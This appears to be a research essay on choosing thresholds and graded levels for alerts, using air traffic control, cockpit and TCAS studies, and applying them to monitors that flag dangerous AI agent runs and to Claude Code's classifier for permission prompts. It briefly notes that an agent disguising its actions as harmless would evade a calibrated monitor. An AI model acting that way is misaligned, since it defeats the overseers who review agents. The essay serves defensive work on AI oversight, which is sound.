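At Houston, FAA staff had relaxed settings to avoid false alarms, which made a true warning come too late. Designers who worry most about such failures would rather tolerate false alerts. They argue that the threshold should be low because a miss can kill people, while a false alert takes a few seconds to deal with. They also argue that trained people can sort the true alerts from the false ones.

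The first part of this argument is mostly arithmetic, but the claim about trained people is empirical. The best field evidence for it is a 2009 study of five US control centres.

### Unequal costs

Suppose an alerting system estimates the probability P that a case is dangerous. Let C_M be the cost of a miss and C_F the cost of a false alert, and assume that correct alerts and correct silences cost nothing. Staying silent then costs P × C_M on average, and raising an alert costs (1 − P) × C_F. The alert is the cheaper choice whenever

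P > C_F ÷ (C_F + C_M)

If a false alert and a miss are equally bad, the system should raise an alert only when danger is more likely than not. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it should raise one whenever the chance of danger is above about 1 in 1,000. Most of its alerts may then be false, so a low PPV doesn't by itself mean the threshold was badly chosen.

However, Colcombe (2006) points out in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, a doctoral dissertation on cockpit alerts, that the rarity of real dangers is a reason to tolerate fewer false alerts. When dangers are rare, it takes strong evidence to raise P, the probability that a danger is real, to even 1 in 1,000.

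In the worked example, lowering the monitor's threshold raises the number of dangerous runs it catches each day from 5.7 to 9, and the number of false alerts from 13 to 1,000. That is about 300 extra false alerts for each extra dangerous run caught, or 25 hours of reading at five minutes per alert. If the run could do serious damage, catching it seems worth 25 hours of a reviewer's time.

However, this average makes the lower threshold look better than it is, because the last alerts it adds have the lowest scores. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a run that just reaches the lower threshold has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being dangerous. Reviewers would have to read for about 160 hours to find one more dangerous run among such alerts. Someone willing to spend 50 hours to avoid a miss should set the threshold between the two thresholds compared here.

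The rule also assumes that a false alert does a fixed amount of harm, which may be wrong. In *ATC Signaling Systems*, a literature review for the FAA, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) report that designers of medical and air traffic alarms choose sensitive settings because they presume that false alarms do less damage than misses. Ruskin and colleagues advise caution, since many studies have found that false alarms reduce trust more than misses do. They also cite the Deepwater Horizon oil rig disaster. For a year beforehand, a combustible-gas alarm on the rig had been off so that false alarms wouldn't disturb the crew at night. A threshold chosen to avoid misses can therefore cause them, if false alarms lead people to turn the alarm off.

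### False alerts at five control centres

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar records of five en route centres. For each of 495 conflict alerts, they examined the surrounding aircraft tracks to work out whether the alert was true, whether an aircraft's path changed in a way that indicated a response from the controller, and how long the response took.

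The journal article reports 495 alerts, of which 45% were false. The false-alert rate ranged from 28% at one centre to 58% at another. A companion conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), gives slightly different totals of 497 alerts and 47% false.

Both rates are much lower than Allendoerfer and colleagues' estimate that 87% of en route conflict alerts were unnecessary. The difference probably comes mainly from the definitions, since a true alert can still be unnecessary.

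Wickens and colleagues found that controllers didn't respond to more of their alerts at centres with more false alerts, but found no evidence that the additional unanswered alerts were true ones. Responses at those centres weren't slower either. If false alerts had been teaching controllers to ignore the system, those controllers should have left more true alerts unanswered and responded more slowly. According to the companion paper, losses of separation were also no more common where the false alert rate was higher.

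The rise in non-responses does not by itself show that controllers ignored more true alerts. If controllers acted on every true alert and no false ones, they would leave 28% of alerts without a response at a centre where 28% were false, and 58% at a centre where 58% were false. The non-response rate would roughly double even though nobody had ignored a real conflict. A study of the cry-wolf effect therefore has to separate true alerts from false ones, which Allendoerfer and colleagues' counts of non-responses didn't do.

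Controllers also often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. Wickens and colleagues consider this anticipation desirable, and it helps explain why false alerts did so little visible harm. A controller who is already watching two aircraft can quickly tell whether an alert about them deserves action. In their review, Ruskin and colleagues attribute the result to controllers' professionalism and constant engagement with their task. They add that false alerts may sometimes improve controllers' awareness, presumably by drawing their attention to aircraft worth watching, but this is a hypothesis. Rice worked on both the review and the original study.

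When a conflict was harder to visualise, controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with it less. A controller can fairly easily see that two aircraft at the same height are converging, but has more difficulty judging whether a climbing aircraft will pass safely behind a descending one. The lower compliance is a concern because controllers most need alerts in these harder cases.

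Wickens and colleagues conclude that the high false alert rate doesn't appear to cause cry-wolf behaviour in en route air traffic control, and that the conflict alert algorithms don't need substantial changes. They allow that designers might modify the system to better handle conflicts that are hard to visualise.

### How much weight the field study can bear

The study has a big advantage over the accident investigations and the FAA's 2007 study, because it compares how working controllers who face different rates of false alerts respond to true ones. But it covers only five centres. A correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily miss a moderate relationship between false alerts and poor responses.

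The study is also limited by its small number of true alerts, about 270 of the 495, or an average of 54 per centre. If the cry-wolf effect made controllers at the worst centre ignore one more true alert in every 50, the sample would include only about one extra case. That increase would still be a serious safety problem, since five centres can produce thousands of alerts in a week.

The comparison is also correlational. The centres presumably differ in traffic, airspace and working habits as well as in their false alert rates. If the centres with more false alerts also had simpler traffic or more experienced staff, those advantages could hide some of the harm from false alerts. A comparison between centres also can't reveal a cry-wolf effect that is equally strong at all of them. Even at the best centre, 28% of alerts were false, so the study included no controllers who were used to a nearly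 perfect system.

I think the most serious objection is that if a controller had already seen a conflict beforehand, acting on it promptly is weak evidence that the controller trusted the alert.

The FAA team's recordings suggest that this is common, since controllers had started about two-thirds of their responses to CAs before the alert. A proper test would look only at conflicts that the controller had missed, which are the cases the alert exists for, but radar tracks can't identify them. The finding about conflicts that are hard to visualise comes closest to such a test, and it suggests weaker compliance.

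Supporters of a low threshold can reply that controllers who find most conflicts before the alert can tolerate frequent false alerts, because they need the alert only as a backup. But this argument applies only to people who can watch the same traffic as the system.

Even trained controllers probably also have a limit to how many false alerts they will tolerate. In the faulty West African system, where more than 99% of alerts were false, about a quarter of the controllers surveyed said they inhibited the alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* partly attributes the absence of incidents to controllers' anticipation. The two studies are compatible, because controllers may cope well when half of their alerts are false but stop checking when nearly all of them are.

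### Student pilots with a traffic display

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports two laboratory experiments, each with 12 student pilots. They came closer than a field study can to holding everything else constant while the alert threshold changed.

The pilots used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a box on a screen, as a stand-in for flying. A small traffic display in the corner showed other aircraft, and a new one appeared every 10 seconds. About half of them were on course to pass within 3 nautical miles, and the pilots had to click on those. An alerting system flagged conflicts, but the pilots knew that it could miss some and raise false alarms. They were told to give the joystick task slightly more priority than the traffic display.

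Within each experiment, the researchers varied whether the cursor was easy or hard to control, whether the alert was a coloured border or a synthesised voice, and whether it had two levels or three. The threshold differed between the experiments, so the system made equal numbers of false alarms and misses in the first and four false alarms for every miss in the second. The counts in the table are for each block of 80 aircraft with the two-level alert, and the last two rows combine the two-level and three-level results.

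| | Experiment 1, higher threshold | Experiment 2, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 36 | 36 |
| Misses | 10 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 16 |
| Correct silences | 24 | 24 |
| Share of alerts that were correct (PPV) | 78% | 69% |
| Share of silences that were correct (NPV) | 71% | 86% |
| Tracking error | 273.7 | 244.7 |
| Pilots' sensitivity to conflicts (d′) | 1.89 | 3.38 |

With the lower threshold, the pilots had about 11% less tracking error and were much better at telling conflicts from harmless traffic. Wickens and Colcombe take this as support for a low threshold. They attribute the better tracking to pilots relying on the system, because when it rarely misses a conflict, pilots can attend to flying and don't need to check the traffic display until an alert comes.

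Compliance fell less than the theory predicts. Pilots took about a second longer to respond to conflicts in the second experiment, but only when tracking was easy or when the alert had three levels, and the difference for three-level alerts fell just short of statistical significance. The overall difference in response time was not significant. Among conflicts that the system had correctly flagged, compliance with the two-level alert increased. The article's abstract reports only that compliance decreased.

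The abstract of Colcombe's dissertation appears to contradict the article on a more important point. According to the abstract, pilots did worse on their other tasks when systems gave more false alarms, with higher tracking error and less accurate working memory. But the body of the dissertation reports the same results as the article, with tracking error falling from 273.70 to 244.70. Colcombe describes this as an improvement and concludes that the data support designers' preference for low thresholds. The experiments don't support the claim about working memory either, because both memory experiments used only the lower threshold and so had no comparison. The abstract is almost certainly mistaken, and the article is right that tracking improved.

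The reason for the improvement is less certain. If pilots had relied on the system more, they should have spent more time looking at the tracking task, but Colcombe's eye-movement data showed no difference between the experiments. She suggests that the lower threshold freed general mental effort rather than visual attention, which is possible but harder to check.

The large gain in accuracy is even harder to explain. The alerting system was only slightly more sensitive in the second experiment (a d′ of 1.54 rather than 1.33 for the two-level alert). Wickens and Colcombe suggest that slower responses gave each conflict more time to develop, which made it easier to judge. But responses were slower only when tracking was easy, and accuracy improved about as much when tracking was hard. They acknowledge that the gain remains partly unexplained. Each experiment used a different group of only 12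 pilots, so some of the gain could reflect differences between the groups.

A third alert level didn't help. In the three-level conditions, an amber border or the words "traffic traffic" marked aircraft that would pass at 3 or 4 miles, where it was hardest to tell a conflict from a near miss. Pilots responded more slowly to this middle level than to the highest one, as the researchers had hoped, but their tracking didn't improve, and in the first experiment it was worse with three levels than with two. Colcombe thinks the decision may have been too simple for the extra information to be useful, particularly as the pilots could inspect the traffic themselves.

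The form of the alert affected how much false alerts disrupted pilots. Spoken alerts helped pilots detect conflicts in the first experiment without harming their tracking. In the second, where alerts were more frequent, tracking was slightly worse with spoken alerts than with coloured ones, though this difference was also not statistically significant. In the memory experiments, pilots did mental arithmetic with headings, altitudes and speeds. With the numbers on screen, they took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to conflicts when the alert came early in a problem and 11.2 seconds when it came late, apparently because they wanted to finish first. So whether a false alert takes up only seconds of a pilot's time depends partly on what it interrupts.

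The main limitation is that the second experiment's "false-alarm-prone" system was still right more than two-thirds of the time. It raised only 6 more alerts than the first system in each block of about 14 minutes, and a real conflict occurred about every 20 seconds. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending the result to systems that watch for very rare events, where the PPV may be well below 50% and the cry-wolf effect could be much larger.

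### Choosing a threshold for an AI monitor

On this view, a company should set its monitor's threshold by weighing the harm from a miss against the harm from a false alert, rather than starting from a target PPV. It should also use different thresholds for different dangers. The monitor should alert on much weaker evidence when an agent may be copying credentials to an outside server than when it may have skipped a failing test. The threshold should be higher if an alert automatically stops the agent, because a false alert can then waste hours of work, whereas one that only sends a trajectory to a reviewer wastes minutes.

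A low threshold can still be the better choice even if the cry-wolf effect is substantial. In the worked example, the lower threshold sends reviewers 9 dangerous runs a day and the higher one sends 5.7. Reviewers therefore catch more dangerous runs with the lower threshold as long as they recognise them more than about 63% as often as they would with the higher one. If they would recognise 95% of dangerous runs at the higher threshold, where 30% of alerts are real, that rate could fall to about 60% at the lower threshold before the advantage disappeared.

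A company can't tell from either aviation study whether the fall would be larger than that, because the alerts in both studies were true much more often than the monitor's. About 42% of alerts were true even at the centre with the most false alerts, and 69% were true in the study of student pilots. At the lower threshold, 0.9% of the monitor's alerts are true, which is closer to the rate for the faulty West African system.

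Staffing sets a firmer limit, because reading all of the roughly 1,009 daily alerts takes ten or eleven people. If half as many reviewers read alerts in the order they arrive, they would open about 500 a day and see 4.5 dangerous runs, fewer than they would see with the higher threshold. A company that can't hire more reviewers should raise the threshold until its reviewers can read every alert, or have them read the highest-scoring alerts first, which has much the same effect.

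## The case for graded alerts

An alert that is either on or off looks the same whether the system had overwhelming evidence or only just enough to raise it. Supporters of graded alerts would use several levels, so that reviewers can deal with some alerts at once and leave others until later. They accept that most alerts will be false when the danger is rare, and try to limit the harm those false alerts do.

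The monitor in the worked example could use both of its thresholds. Runs scoring above the higher one would produce about 19 top-level alerts a day, of which 5.7 (30%) are real. Runs scoring between the two would produce about 990 low-level alerts a day, of which 3.3 (one in 300) are real. The monitor would flag the same runs as it did with the lower threshold alone. But reviewers would know that they could find nearly two-thirds of the flagged dangerous runs in an hour and a half by reading the top-level alerts first, and that finding the rest would take another 82 hours of reading.

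Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend that the FAA develop and test graded versions of Conflict Alert and Minimum Safe Altitude Warning, because raising the positive predictive value while keeping the hit rate high is so hard. The most common situations would get the least conspicuous display, which should reduce the harm from nuisance alerts. Controllers would rarely hear the loudest sound, so they would have less reason to turn it down.

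### Urgency, likelihood and severity

A system can grade its alerts by urgency (how soon someone must act), by likelihood (how probable the danger is) or by severity (how much harm it would do). Each requires different information.

Urgency is the easiest thing for an air traffic system to grade, because the software already calculates how long the aircraft have until they lose separation. To set the boundaries between alert levels, the designer also needs to know how long people take to respond. An AI monitor would need to determine what the agent is about to do and how quickly it could do it.

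Grading by urgency also eases the look-ahead trade-off, since the system can give an early notice quietly and sound the loud alarm only for conflicts that persist. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite experiments in which combining a long look-ahead with urgency information improved people's performance and trust and distracted them less.

Likelihood is harder to estimate. In the FAA team's example, the software projects a loss of separation in 75 seconds, but it also has data showing that only 5% of similar situations ended in one. To produce that figure, someone has to compare many past alerts with what happened afterwards. This is tricky because controllers intervene. None of the conflict alerts the team sampled ended in an operational error, so a model trained on those outcomes would rate every conflict alert as harmless. The model would instead have to estimate what would have happened if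 nobody had acted.

Severity depends on facts that may not be in the data a monitoring system receives. Collision-warning software can estimate how close two aircraft will come, but a monitor for an AI agent would need information about which systems the agent can reach and whether anyone could undo the damage.

These measures can rank the same cases differently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that one agent is about to delete a company's customer database, and a 60% chance that another faked a test result yesterday. The faked result is much more likely, but the deletion would be more severe and leaves less time to respond. With a single scale of "high, medium, low", reviewers couldn't tell which measure the designer had in mind, and a reviewer who took "high" to mean "probably real" would lose trust in an alert that meant "serious if real".

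### Warnings, cautions and advisories in the cockpit

Cockpit designers grade alerts by urgency because US regulations require it. The rule for large aircraft, FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), has been in force since January 2011 and defines three levels:

- A warning is for conditions that require the crew's immediate awareness and immediate response.
- A caution is for conditions that require immediate awareness and a later response.
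- An advisory is for conditions that require awareness and may require a later response.

Warnings must be red and cautions amber or yellow. Advisories can be any colour except red or green. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, such as a light and a sound, because the crew needs to notice them immediately, while an advisory needs only one. The FAA's accompanying circular, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), suggests putting advisories where the crew is expected to look periodically.

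The circular adds a category above ordinary warnings for dangers such as flying towards the ground. With only a general warning light and tone, the crew would lose time looking elsewhere to find out what was wrong. These time-critical warnings therefore have their own voice message or tone and their own display in front of each pilot. They have the highest priority, followed by other warnings, cautions and advisories. Normally one alert sounds at a time, and a more urgent alert interrupts a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response.

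Much of the circular is about keeping the levels meaningful. It advises manufacturers not to raise an alert for conditions the crew doesn't need to know about. The rule limits the use of red, amber and yellow for other purposes because, the circular explains, crews could otherwise become desensitised to those colours. Designers can also move an alert to a higher level in some phases of flight, or combine several alerts with the same cause into a single higher-level alert.

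These levels indicate how fast the crew should respond if the condition is real, not how likely it is to be real. The regulation separately requires designers to minimise the effects of false alerts. Grading by urgency alone works best when sensors are reliable and the correct response is already known. According to the circular, aircraft procedures such as checklists normally define the crew's response. The FAA based its guidance on its own and the industry's experience, so the cockpit rule is evidence that graded alerts are practical, but it doesn't measure how much they help.

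### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

There are good data on how pilots respond to the highest level of one graded cockpit alert, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS equipment on board an aircraft detects other aircraft nearby. It first gives a traffic advisory, which helps the pilots find the other aircraft and prepares them for a possible resolution advisory. The resolution advisory follows if the risk of collision persists, and instructs them to climb, descend, level off or otherwise control their vertical speed.

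Pilots are supposed to follow resolution advisories, but US crews may decline if they believe following one would be unsafe, or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. IATA's *Assessment of pilot response to TCAS RA guidance material* describes TCAS as a last resort and calls an immediate and correct response essential. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes official guidance that by not responding, a crew "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

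Resolution advisories are also rare. *Assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RA* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) analysed a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours, and found one resolution advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flew 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. If people respond well to alerts that are rare, urgent and explicit, compliance should be close to perfect.

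*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), an expanded version of the study, measured each aircraft's vertical speed 8 seconds after the advisory. By the strict industry standard, only 38% of pilots had followed it correctly.

That standard is too strict. Pilots have 5 seconds to react, and the aircraft then has 3 seconds to change its vertical speed by about 1,450 feet per minute. An aircraft climbing at 2,100 feet per minute when TCAS issued an advisory to level off would still be climbing at 650 after those 8 seconds, and the strict method could class the pilot's correct response as a manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The researchers devised a second method that allows for reaction time and the aircraft's acceleration. By this method, 55% of pilots followed the advisory. The table combines their figures for different directions.

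| Response after 8 seconds | Climb or descend (270 advisories) | Level off (624 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31% | 65% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No clear response | 23% | 2% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | 0% |
| Excessive | 3% | 4% |

Most of the incorrect responses were too weak, so these pilots had noticed the alert and begun to obey it. But pilots showed no clear response to nearly a quarter of the advisories to climb or descend. Pilots in level flight were the least likely to respond. Of 38 who were told to climb or descend, 24 showed no clear response and only 2 followed the instruction correctly.

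The radar data don't show why. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. Some resolution advisories are nuisance alerts, because TCAS can issue an instruction to level off when the aircraft is already about to level off at a safe height, 1,000 feet above or below the other one. But pilots complied better with instructions to level off than with those to climb or descend, so nuisance alerts of this kind are unlikely to explain the difference.

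Failing to comply with advisories seems to have reduced safety. Among encounters in which the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically, the average vertical gap was about 460 feet when pilots correctly followed a climb or descend advisory and about 280 feet when they didn't respond. These groups contained only 7 and 26 cases, so the researchers warn against drawing firm conclusions.

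In other studies, the measured rate of compliance depends heavily on how compliance is defined. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) put airline pilots in a simulator with busy traffic and urged them to use their best judgement. The pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of the time that an advisory lasted, but complied fully in only 68% of runs. They found that a training programme was effective, whereas changes to the traffic display made no significant difference. In *TCAS RA Survey*, a pilot survey covering the five years to 2017, about 15% of the pilots who had received a resolution advisory reported at least one that the crew had not followed as commanded.

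The wording of an alert can cause errors too. An earlier version of TCAS told pilots to "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", and many increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. According to *TCAS II version 7.1*, the designers changed the words to "Level off, level off" to prevent this.

None of these studies compared TCAS with an ungraded version, so they can't show how much its two alert levels help. They do show that making the highest level rare doesn't ensure a correct response. The crew also has to understand the instruction immediately and have practised carrying it out.

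### Three levels for air traffic controllers

Allendoerfer and colleagues propose a graded conflict alert for air traffic controllers, based on the time left before two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. In the table, a traffic advisory is a routine message from the controller telling a pilot about another aircraft, and a traffic alert is an urgent one.

| Level | Time until loss of separation | What the controller does | Display and sound |
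|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Long | Monitors the situation; should give a traffic advisory; no immediate instruction needed | "CA" in red above the aircraft's call sign, flashing slowly; no sound |
| Alert | Short | Gives monitoring a high priority; must give a traffic advisory; should give a traffic alert and an immediate instruction | "CA" above the call sign; the aircraft's whole label in red, flashing slowly; slow, low-pitched tone |
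| Alarm | Loss of separation imminent | Gives it the highest priority; must give a traffic alert and an immediate instruction, preferably in urgent wording | "CA" above the call sign; the whole label in red, flashing fast; fast, high-pitched tone |

This design's best feature is that each level corresponds to a different action. A controller who gets a notification can watch and wait without failing to comply. The FAA team's recordings suggest that controllers did this with most conflict alerts anyway. If the software had classed the alert before the Washington collision as imminent, the design would also have made it look and sound different from the tower's routine alerts.

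The team says the main difficulty is setting the boundaries between levels, and suggests basing them on how long people take to recognise an alert and pass an instruction to the pilot. The alarm boundary therefore has to be well above the 20-second minimum, and the alert has to start earlier still.

Using red for all three levels seems to be a mistake. The cockpit rule reserves red for conditions that need an immediate response, and although that rule doesn't apply to control rooms, its reasoning does. If notifications are the most common level, controllers will mostly see red when they don't have to do anything. The team presented its table as an example and recommended testing prototypes before adopting any design.

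### Experiments on likelihood alarms

Most experiments on graded alerts have tested likelihood rather than urgency. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) gave people a tracking task and had them watch four numbers at the same time, deciding whether these came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using either colours or a synthesised voice. The researchers found that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks, and that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the tasks without necessarily demanding more of it.

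*Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) compared likelihood alarms with ordinary two-state ones. Forty students flew two simulated 20-minute flights, keeping the aircraft level and managing its fuel while an alarm system monitored the engines. They could ignore an alarm or acknowledge it to get more information about the engine. The alarms were right either 10% or 90% of the time. Students made more accurate decisions with likelihood alarms, and the gain was larger when the alarms were usually false.

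This experiment resembles AI monitoring more closely than the others do, because acknowledging an alarm meant looking further into it. The larger gain at 10% is also encouraging. A likelihood level can add little to an alarm system that is already right 90% of the time. But even 10% is about eleven times the PPV of the monitor in the worked example.

In a later experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, participants using a two-state alarm that was right 43% of the time responded to about 70% of its alerts. Other participants used a system that alerted at the same threshold but divided its alerts into alarms, which were right 88% of the time, and warnings, which were right 29% of the time. They responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings.

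With graded alerts, participants responded to fewer alerts overall, 47% instead of 70%, but chose them better. If they couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a level, they responded to about 34% of the false alerts and about 64% of the true ones, instead of 70% of each.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk (2014), in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, then tested whether another level would help. They assigned each of 44 students to one of three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. The students did subtraction problems to order chemicals while a control system checked 100 containers of the finished product, 30 of which were faulty. After each check, the students had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, using only the colour and wording of the signal. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 points for each good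 container they repaired or faulty one they passed.

Each of the three systems raised 68 alerts and showed green for the other 32 containers. The two-state system used only red alerts, the three-stage system used red and yellow, and the four-stage system added amber between them. The last two rows of the table are estimates calculated from the response rates, assuming that students couldn't tell true alerts from false ones within a colour.

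| | Two-state | Three-stage | Four-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: share correct | 43% | 88% | 88% |
| Red: alerts acted on | 38 of 68 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Amber: share correct | – | – | 50% |
| Amber: alerts acted on | – | – | 12 of 18 |
| Yellow: share correct | – | 29% | 18% |
| Yellow: alerts acted on | – | 12 of 52 | 1 of 34 |
| Unnecessary repairs (estimate) | 22 | 10 | 9 |
| Faulty containers flagged but not repaired (estimate) | 13 | 12 | 9 |

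Students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. Misses didn't differ significantly between the systems, but with only about 15 people per group, the study could easily have failed to detect a moderate difference. Performance on the ordering task didn't differ either, whereas Wiczorek and Manzey had found that their graded system improved it.

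The payoffs limit what the experiment can show about safety alerts. Because students lost 2 points for either kind of mistake, they should have acted only on alerts that were more likely than not to be right. With the two-state system, that meant ignoring every alert. The researchers call the low response rate a cry-wolf effect, but students would have lost fewer points by responding even less often. If the penalty for a miss had been 10 times the penalty for an unnecessary repair, the best strategy would have been to act on every colour except green, and the levels would have made no difference to anyone who followed it.

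### How many levels help

The extra level in the four-stage system added no information that should have changed students' decisions. With equal penalties, someone who acted only on red alerts would have made about 17 mistakes with either graded system. In practice, students made about 22 with three stages and 18 with four. With three stages, they acted on almost a quarter of the yellow warnings, though fewer than a third were correct. With four stages, yellow was a weaker signal, and they rarely responded to it.

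Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk suggest that students may have reduced the four stages to two, treating yellow like green and acting on most of the rest. If so, a two-state alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well. It would have raised 34 alerts, about two-thirds of them correct. They were already running studies to test this.

People can use only as many alert levels as they have different responses. The students could repair a container or leave it alone, so they needed only two categories. The student pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments also had only two choices, and they got no benefit from a third alert level. Cockpit crews have a different response to each of the three levels in the regulation. A reviewer who can stop an agent, investigate it immediately or read the case later could also use three levels.

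Adding levels beyond that number creates problems. People have to learn and remember what each level means, and sounds become harder to tell apart. Each additional boundary is another place where noisy data can push a borderline case back and forth between levels. The designer also has fewer past cases at each level for estimating how often its alerts are right.

### When people ignore the lowest level

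Students acted on one in 34 yellow warnings, though about six in 34 were correct. Adding a low alert level to avoid missing dangers may therefore not help, because people respond to it as if there were no alert.

Ignoring it was the right decision for the students, but it might not be for a reviewer. In the worked example, a company may well decide that finding each dangerous run among the low-level alerts is worth 25 hours of reading. If reviewers read none of those alerts, the monitor works as though it had only the higher threshold, and its designers may wrongly believe it protects against another 3.3 dangerous runs a day.

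I don't think this is a strong argument against grading, because a person with too many alerts will neglect some anyway. With a two-state alarm, the neglected alerts include some of the most important ones. In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, participants ignored about 30% of all two-state alerts but only 1% of the top-level graded ones.

Reviewers still need a specific duty to read low-level alerts. A company could set a deadline for reading them, or have reviewers read a fixed number chosen at random each day. Counting how many alerts reviewers opened would show whether they were doing this. If nobody has time to read any of the low-level alerts, the company should stop counting them as protection.

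### When a score is fit to show as a likelihood

The students in the chemical plant experiment practised for about 20 minutes with feedback on their mistakes, and the researchers then told them how often each colour was right. The experiment therefore tested alert levels whose accuracy the students knew. If a level marked "probable" were right only 2% of the time, reviewers would either waste effort on it or learn to distrust all the levels.

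A score is well calibrated if the runs it rates at 30% are dangerous about 30% of the time. An AI monitor's suspicion score can be good at ranking runs without being well calibrated. Suppose a company tests its monitor on a set of runs, half of them dangerous, and finds that 90% of those with a certain score are dangerous. That score is nine times as common among dangerous runs as among harmless ones. In real use, where 10 runs in 1,000,000 are dangerous, the chance that a run with the same score is dangerous is about 1 in 11,000. A display that showed "90%" would overstate the probability by a factor of about 10,000.

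To show a score as a likelihood, a company would have to check it against real traffic or correct it for the real base rate. People would need to judge a random sample of runs at every score level, including runs the monitor hadn't flagged, and should do so without seeing the scores. If they saw a high score, they could be more inclined to judge an ambiguous run dangerous, which would make the monitor seem better calibrated than it was.

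In the worked example, the company can check how many of its top-level alerts are real. Reviewers would read about 560 of them in a month, enough to establish that the true share is between roughly 26% and 34%. The lowest level is much harder to check. A random sample of 1,000 alerts from that level would take 83 hours to read and would contain about three dangerous runs, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The company could reasonably label the top level "about 3 in 10 are real", but it should label the bottom one "fewer than 1 in 100" rather than give a precise figure.

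The company would also have to repeat the check after changing the monitor or the agents it watches, because a new agent may misbehave in ways that the monitor scores differently. An agent that deliberately makes its actions look harmless would get low scores even if the monitor had been well calibrated on earlier agents. A low likelihood is therefore a poor reason to leave a run unread if the agent had enough access to do serious damage.

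## The case for letting automated reviewers screen alerts before people see them

Reviewers can use grades to decide which alerts to read first, but someone still has to read the rest. In the worked example, that means about 990 low-level alerts a day, which take about 82 hours to read. Anthropic and OpenAI now give most of this kind of work to software. Their practice reflects the view that people are bad at checking many routine cases in a row, so automated reviewers should decide most cases and refer only a few to a person.

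Much of the evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. By default, Claude Code used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. These permission prompts resemble alerts from a monitor with a very low threshold, because most of them concern harmless actions. In a newer setting called auto mode, an AI model called a classifier decides whether to allow or block each action, instead of the user.

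### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured, and nothing dangerous ran if they approved. Anthropic then gave the classifier the same commands.

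| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have blocked 943 commands, only 6 more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16 of those 116 instead of 6. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, though the difference is weaker evidence of this if many testers saw the same few commands.

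Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Some of the decline may be a selection effect, since testers who approve everything quickly see more prompts. But long sessions can't explain why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on. Testers may have already had a habit of clicking "approve", or a single command may be the wrong thing to ask a person to review.

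Figures from ordinary use also support this. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans for whole pieces of work. The 97% rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because attentive users would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. And people reject plans for reasons other than danger, such as disliking the design. Still, the plan figure shows that the same users do object when a question is large enough for them to have an opinion about it.

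Many users have turned off some or all of the permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands (direct instructions to the operating system) run without asking. About 5% had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed entirely. Like the tape over the MSAW speaker, these settings silence useful prompts along with useless ones. So for many users, the realistic alternative to automated screening is no review rather than careful human review.

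### How far the comparison carries

Anthropic tested its own product and published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. A research vendor recruited the testers and recorded their decisions, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome.

The testers weren't working on their own code either, which probably mattered in two ways. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. They also had no intentions of their own to compare a command with. A programmer who asked an agent to fix a typo knows immediately that it shouldn't be deleting a database, but someone following a study's instructions may not. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made testers more careful, but that is unlikely to have cancelled out both effects.

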